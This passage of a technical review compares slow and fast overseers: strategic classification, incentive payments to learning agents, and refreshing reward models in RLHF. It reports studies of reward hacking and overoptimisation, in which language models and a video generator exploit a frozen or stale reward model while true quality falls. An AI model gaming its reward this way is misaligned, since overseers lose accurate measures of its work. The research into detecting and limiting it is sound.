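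LACONIC nevertheless gave similar results over a tenfold range of step sizes. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, final accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 48.3% and length from 2,055 to 2,123 tokens. Halving the ceiling from 0.3 to 0.15 at the fastest step size also changed little. The choice of step size matters less because the 4,000-token maximum limits how far the average length can exceed the budget, and penalizing only the excess stops λ from pushing answers far below it.

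Slower adjustment had a clearer benefit when Wen, Bai and colleagues changed the maximum length on a schedule. They compared cycles of 320, 480 and 640 steps. During the shortening phase, accuracy fell sharply in the two faster cycles but only mildly in the slowest. The slowest cycle also shortened the answers most.

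## Reward models, classifiers and incentives that change slowly

The overseers described so far adjusted the weight of a cost they could measure more or less correctly. With a reward model or a spam filter, the measure itself is a guess based on past examples, and its developers correct it only now and then. Slow correction commits the overseer to a rule, which makes the learner's response predictable enough to plan for, but it also gives the learner time to find and exploit the rule's mistakes.

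### Speed decides who leads

In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first, and the follower sees the move and responds. A bank that announces how it uses credit scores is a leader, and loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their scores are followers. A bank that understands this chooses a rule that will still work after applicants adapt to it.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that relative speed determines who leads. In their model, a decision-maker sets a rule, a population of agents chooses how to behave under it, and each side tries to minimise its own loss. In each epoch, the slower side makes one update and then the faster side makes τ updates. The agents' pace is fixed, but the decision-maker can choose to update more slowly or more quickly than they do.

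If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers will write emails that get past that particular filter. But if the company retrains its filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, an email's success depends mostly on how the retrained filter treats it. Spammers then do best by choosing emails that cause the company to retrain the filter in their favour, which makes the spammers the leaders.

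Zrnic and colleagues prove that when τ is large, both sides approach the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. In each epoch, a slow decision-maker tries a small random variation of its rule, measures its loss after the agents have responded, and moves towards variations with low loss. Over T epochs, its total excess loss grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), so halving the bound on the average excess takes 16 times as many epochs. The proof assumes that the decision-maker's loss, measured after the agents respond, is a convex function of its rule.

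The agents don't have to converge fully in each epoch. A fixed τ is enough if they use gradient descent on a suitably curved loss and start each epoch where they stopped in the last one. If they restarted from an arbitrary point each time, a fixed τ would leave errors that add up in proportion to T.

For an ordinary multiplier, the duality result from the first section implies that the best achievable value is the same whichever side moves first. The order can matter when the two sides have different goals, as spammers and email companies do.

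### When the faster overseer does better

It might seem that a decision-maker should always want to lead, but Zrnic and colleagues found common learning problems in which both sides do better if the agents lead. One is linear regression. Suppose a company predicts an outcome y as w times a single feature x. Naturally, x has mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals x plus noise. People want high predictions, and each can raise x by up to 3 without changing y. If everyone raises x by μ, the company's loss, apart from the noise, is:

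½ [(1 − w)² + (μw)²]

The average prediction rises by μw, which is the people's gain.

If the company is slow, any positive w gives people a reason to raise x by the full 3. The company's best choice is then w = 0.1, so it nearly ignores the feature. If the company is fast, it retrains to w = 1/(1 + μ²) after each change in behaviour. People then gain μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1.

| Company's speed | Rise in x | Weight w | Company's loss | People's gain |
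|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than the people (leads) | 3 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Faster than the people (follows) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

People manipulate less when the company adjusts quickly, because they have learned that heavy manipulation makes the company stop using the feature. In this model, both sides gain from a company that adjusts quickly whenever people can raise x by more than 1, and speed makes no difference otherwise.

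Zrnic and colleagues also prove a result for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. If only people with a true label of "no" can manipulate their features, neither side does worse with a fast decision-maker than with a slow one. In simulations with a manipulation budget of 2, both sides did better with a fast decision-maker when 10% or 50% of the true labels were "yes". The decision-maker's speed made no difference when 90% were "yes" or when the budget was 1.

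The advantage in the regression example depends on a very restricted rule. If the company could also subtract a constant from its predictions, it could cancel the shift completely whether it led or followed.

It also depends on people learning how the company reacts. Policy gradient training normally treats the current reward model as fixed, so a language model trained this way would keep raising x as long as w was positive, until x reached 3. The fast company would then retrain to w = 0.1, and the outcome would be the same as with a slow company. Retraining a reward model quickly therefore doesn't by itself make a language model limit x.

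Learners that do look ahead can exploit a fast overseer. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-sharing drivers who went offline together to create an artificial shortage, then came back once the pricing algorithm had raised fares. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) recommends reacting as little as possible to recent feedback in such cases, by delaying the response or processing feedback in batches. If an agent values each round 10% less than the one before, a reaction 50 rounds later is worth only 0.5% as much to it as an immediate one. The agent then has little reason to do anything except respond to the current rule, which is the main argument for slowness as a form of commitment.

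### Payments that match the harm to others

Slow commitment can also guide several learners at once. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, consider a planner who charges or subsidises players while they are still learning. Player i chooses an amount x_i, has a private cost ℓ_i(x), and pays p_i for each unit of x_i. The planner wants to minimise a social cost Φ(x). The externality of player i is the part of its marginal social cost that it doesn't bear itself:

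e_i(x) = ∂Φ/∂x_i − ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i

The players move towards new strategies f(x, p), and the planner moves the payments towards the current externalities:

x_{k+1} = x_k + a_k (f(x_k, p_k) − x_k)

p_{k+1} = p_k + b_k (e(x_k) − p_k)

The step sizes follow the two-timescale conditions. Maheshwari and colleagues also give a practical reason to change payments slowly, which is that frequent changes may discourage people from taking part.

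Suppose two farms pump groundwater from the same source, and each farm's pumping makes the other's more expensive. Farm 1 has the cost x_1² + x_1x_2/2 − 15x_1, where the last term is its income, and Farm 2's cost has the same form. The social cost is the sum of the two. Without payments, each farm pumps 6 units, for a joint profit of 72. The best joint profit is 75, at 5 units each. Each farm's externality is half of what the other one pumps. The planner starts with no payments, uses a step size of 0.5, and lets the farms settle before each update:

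1. Each farm pumps 6 units, so the externality is 3 and the payment rises to 1.5 per unit.
2. Each farm pumps 5.4 units, so the externality is 2.7 and the payment rises to 2.1.
3. Each farm pumps 5.16 units, so the externality is 2.58 and the payment rises to 2.34.

The error shrinks by 60% with each update as the payment approaches 2.5, where each farm pumps 5 units.

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) prove in a revised version of *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* that the payments and strategies converge to the social optimum from any starting point. The proof requires the usual two-timescale conditions, with the players' equilibrium as the settled response, and a smooth, strictly convex social cost. It also requires that the payments would approach their correct values from any starting point if the players were always at equilibrium.

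In the farm example, the payment follows dp/ds = 3 − 1.2p, where s is time on the planner's clock, and approaches 2.5 from any starting value. If payments approach their right values only when they start nearby, the proof covers only nearby starting points and small enough step sizes, as in the paper's application to road tolls.

The planner has to know the players' marginal costs at their current strategies, which is easier in some settings. For example, if each household's private cost depends only on its own electricity use, and the social cost is the sum of those private costs plus a public cost, the private costs cancel and the planner needs only the public cost.

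Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, remove the need for private costs altogether. Their planner raises each payment in proportion to the marginal social cost:

p_{k+1} = p_k + b_k ∇Φ(x_k)

Once the farms have settled at an interior equilibrium, both rules change the payments by the same amount. Each farm's own marginal cost plus its payment is then zero, so e_i − p_i equals ∂Φ/∂x_i.

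The two rules differ while the players are still adjusting. The term −p_k in the externality rule adds damping that the social-gradient rule lacks. If the farms follow their own gradients in small steps, payments start to oscillate under the social-gradient rule when the planner's step size exceeds about half the farms' step size, but under the externality rule only when it exceeds roughly their full step size. The planner using the social-gradient rule, who knows less, therefore has to adjust more slowly to avoid oscillation.

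Vasileiou and colleagues prove convergence for any learning rule that reliably tracks the equilibrium, provided the game and the social cost are sufficiently curved. The planner must also know in advance a suitable region that contains the right payments, and it skips any update that would move the payments outside it.

Neither method corrects a mistake in the measure of harm. If the planner in the farm example recognised only half of each externality, the payment would wrongly settle at 1.36, with each farm pumping 5.45 units, and a slower planner would only take longer to reach those values.

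### How a frozen reward model loses accuracy

The second effect of slowness applies to reward models because their errors depend on what the learner does. In standard RLHF, the reward model learns only from the starting language model's answers and then stays frozen. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this can fail even with unlimited data. A reward model generally can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in the data, but a different approximation would be best for the answers the language model gives later.

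A toy example shows how this affects an infrequently updated overseer. Let z be the amount of detail in an answer, and suppose people value the answer at 10z − z²/2, which peaks at z = 10. Across the language model's answers, z is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean m, which starts at 0. The reward model can only represent reward as a straight line in z. When developers fit it to the current answers, the best line has a slope of 10 − m. Each training update to the language model then raises m by 0.1 times that slope.

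If the developers never refit the reward model, its slope stays at 10 and m rises by 1 per update. The answers improve until m reaches 10 and then get worse, while the predicted reward keeps rising. A KL penalty with coefficient β would stop m at 10/β, which is the best value only if β is 1.

With a refit every N updates, each interval multiplies the distance to the best answer by 1 − 0.1N:

| Updates between refits | m after one interval | After two | After three |
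|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 11.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 25 | −12.5 | 43.75 |

With up to 10 updates, m approaches its best value from one side. Between 10 and 20, it overshoots but gets closer each time, and above 20 it diverges. These are the same thresholds as for the loop gain in the section on oscillation, but waiting has the opposite effect here. A multiplier based on a correct cost becomes more stable if the overseer waits, because the learner gets closer to its settled response. In this case the settled response is wrong, so waiting takes the learner further from where the reward model is accurate.

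Experiments show the same divergence between predicted and actual quality. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a reward model scored the individual steps of an agent's work. When the researchers trained it on 10,000 attempts at the task, its scores kept rising during the agent's training, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore recommends judging a reward model both by its fit to existing labels and by its reliability on the answers that training will make more likely.

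### Reusing old labels

New human labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old ones with different weights. A comparison counts for more if the current language model has become more likely to give those two answers. The weight is:

(π_now(y_w) · π_now(y_l)) / (π_start(y_w) · π_start(y_l))

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the other. With enough data and bounded weights, this gives the best reward model for the current policy. At each retraining, the method also resets the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy, since the reward model should now be most accurate there.

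The method was tested on summarisation, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. Over three runs with a language model of 1 billion parameters, ordinary PPO produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. The rate was 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two. When a commercial language model judged the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

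Much of this improvement may have come from letting the policy move further in stages rather than from the new weights. In a separate test with one run per setting, PPO scored 59.6%, moving the KL reference without changing the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To limit noise, the researchers also raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which reduces a millionfold difference in weight to 1.4%.

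Retraining every 100,000 training samples gave a better final result here than retraining every 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that more frequent retraining did worse because each retraining also resets PPO's critic, which gives poor estimates until it has relearned. The old labels also contain no new information about answers that the starting model almost never gave, so frequent retraining helps less than it would with fresh labels.

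### Four rounds of new labels

In iterated RLHF, developers repeat labelling and training with the latest model's answers, as in Safe RLHF's three rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds under controlled conditions. They trained a language model of 410 million parameters against reward models of 70 or 160 million, and a reward model of 7 billion parameters provided the comparisons in place of human judges. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and they ran most settings eight times.

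In the first round, the true score, given by the large reward model, fell below zero when the language model's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, versions that restarted from the original language model kept their true scores above zero even at high divergence. The gap between predicted and true scores narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and none eliminated exploitation.

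Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, perhaps mainly because it gave the reward model more data. Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than training on the newest comparisons alone. Averaging the reward models from different rounds didn't help much either, although it became more competitive when the reward models were larger.

Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice, because it discarded whatever the model had learned by exploiting the previous reward model. When training instead continued from the latest model, some of the damage was permanent, and the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of variety in the model's answers. A model that gives nearly the same answer every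 time leaves few alternatives for training to reinforce and little for judges to compare.

A slow refresh can therefore do harm that later refreshes don't undo, as a slow length penalty may have done in the Leash experiment. Restarting avoids this, but each round has to repeat the earlier training, and the final model can change only as much as one round of training allows.

### Offline, periodic and online updates

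Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared refresh rates more directly. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64. A much larger reward model simulated the human choices. The four methods were:

| Method | Answers that judges compare | When the reward model changes |
|---|---|---|
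| Offline | From the starting model | Never, once policy training begins |
| Periodic | From the model trained in the previous round | Every 400 batches (25,600 comparisons) |
| Online | From the current model | After every batch |
| Online with exploration | From the current model, chosen to be informative | After every batch |

The periodic method retrains both models from their starting points at each refresh, using all the comparisons so far. With 200,000 comparisons, it retrains them about eight times, while the online methods make about 3,100 small updates. The exploration method uses 100 small networks to estimate how uncertain the reward model is. It generates 16 answers for each prompt and selects for comparison the pair whose outcome the networks disagree about most.

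All three alternatives did much better than the offline method. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, online training with exploration matched offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that 1 million online comparisons would match 1 billion offline, but that is far beyond the range they tested. The tenfold gain reflects both frequent updates and a better choice of questions, so it doesn't measure the effect of refresh rate alone.

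They say that periodic training improves as the interval gets shorter, but that retraining from scratch each time takes too much compute. Ackermann and colleagues found that shorter intervals made training worse, but their refreshes added no labels and disrupted the critic. The online method here gets new labels with every update and has no critic to reset.

With fast updates, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to the training signal prevented the collapse. The signal for an answer is otherwise the predicted probability that it beats its rival, minus ½. The nudge may work because lowering an answer's probability shifts probability to other answers that nobody has judged, and the constant counteracts this. Lowering the learning rate postponed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the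 model avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

The simulated judge also scored the final models, so these results show how efficiently the methods learned that judge's preferences. Real people may be less consistent. They also can't judge a new batch within seconds, so an online overseer that depends on them would respond late.

### When frequent refreshes still fail

Refreshing a reward model helps only if the update adds information about quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that reward signals generated entirely by the model often fail to produce a reliable evaluator, and that outside human preference data is still necessary.

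*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies how to refresh a video generator's reward model without new human labels. The reward model scores the generator's internal representation before it becomes a finished video, which lets the generator exploit it very quickly. With the reward model frozen and no other safeguards, videos began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed by update 100. In a second run, continued training on real videos slowed the decline, but over 1,000 updates the share of videos with clear motion still fell from 68% to 28%, even as the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74.

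The researchers then updated the reward model ten times for every update of the generator. The share of videos with motion first rose to between 84% and 90%, depending on the learning rate, but later fell to between 17% and 19% as the generator learned to make almost static videos. Updating the reward model much faster than the generator therefore delayed the failure but didn't prevent it.

Part of the explanation is that the reward model was trained to score each new video below a good real video for the same prompt, although nobody had judged the new videos. The reward model could barely tell generated videos from real ones, and gave both a score of about 0.55. The generator was trained to reach a fixed target of 0.9, so it never met the target and every update pushed it further.

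Su and colleagues changed the target to the score of the matching real video. The reward signal then disappears whenever the generated video scores at least as high, which happened in 44% of updates. After the same amount of further training from the same checkpoint, 69% of videos had motion with the relative target, compared with 57% with the fixed one. Adding a term that keeps the generated video's internal features close to those of the real one raised the share with motion to between 82% and 87%.

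The improved version may not be stable in the long run. It received at most 400 generator updates, and the researchers recorded the collapse of the version without these safeguards after about 550 updates at the same learning rate. After 200 updates, the version without safeguards still produced motion in 78% of its videos.
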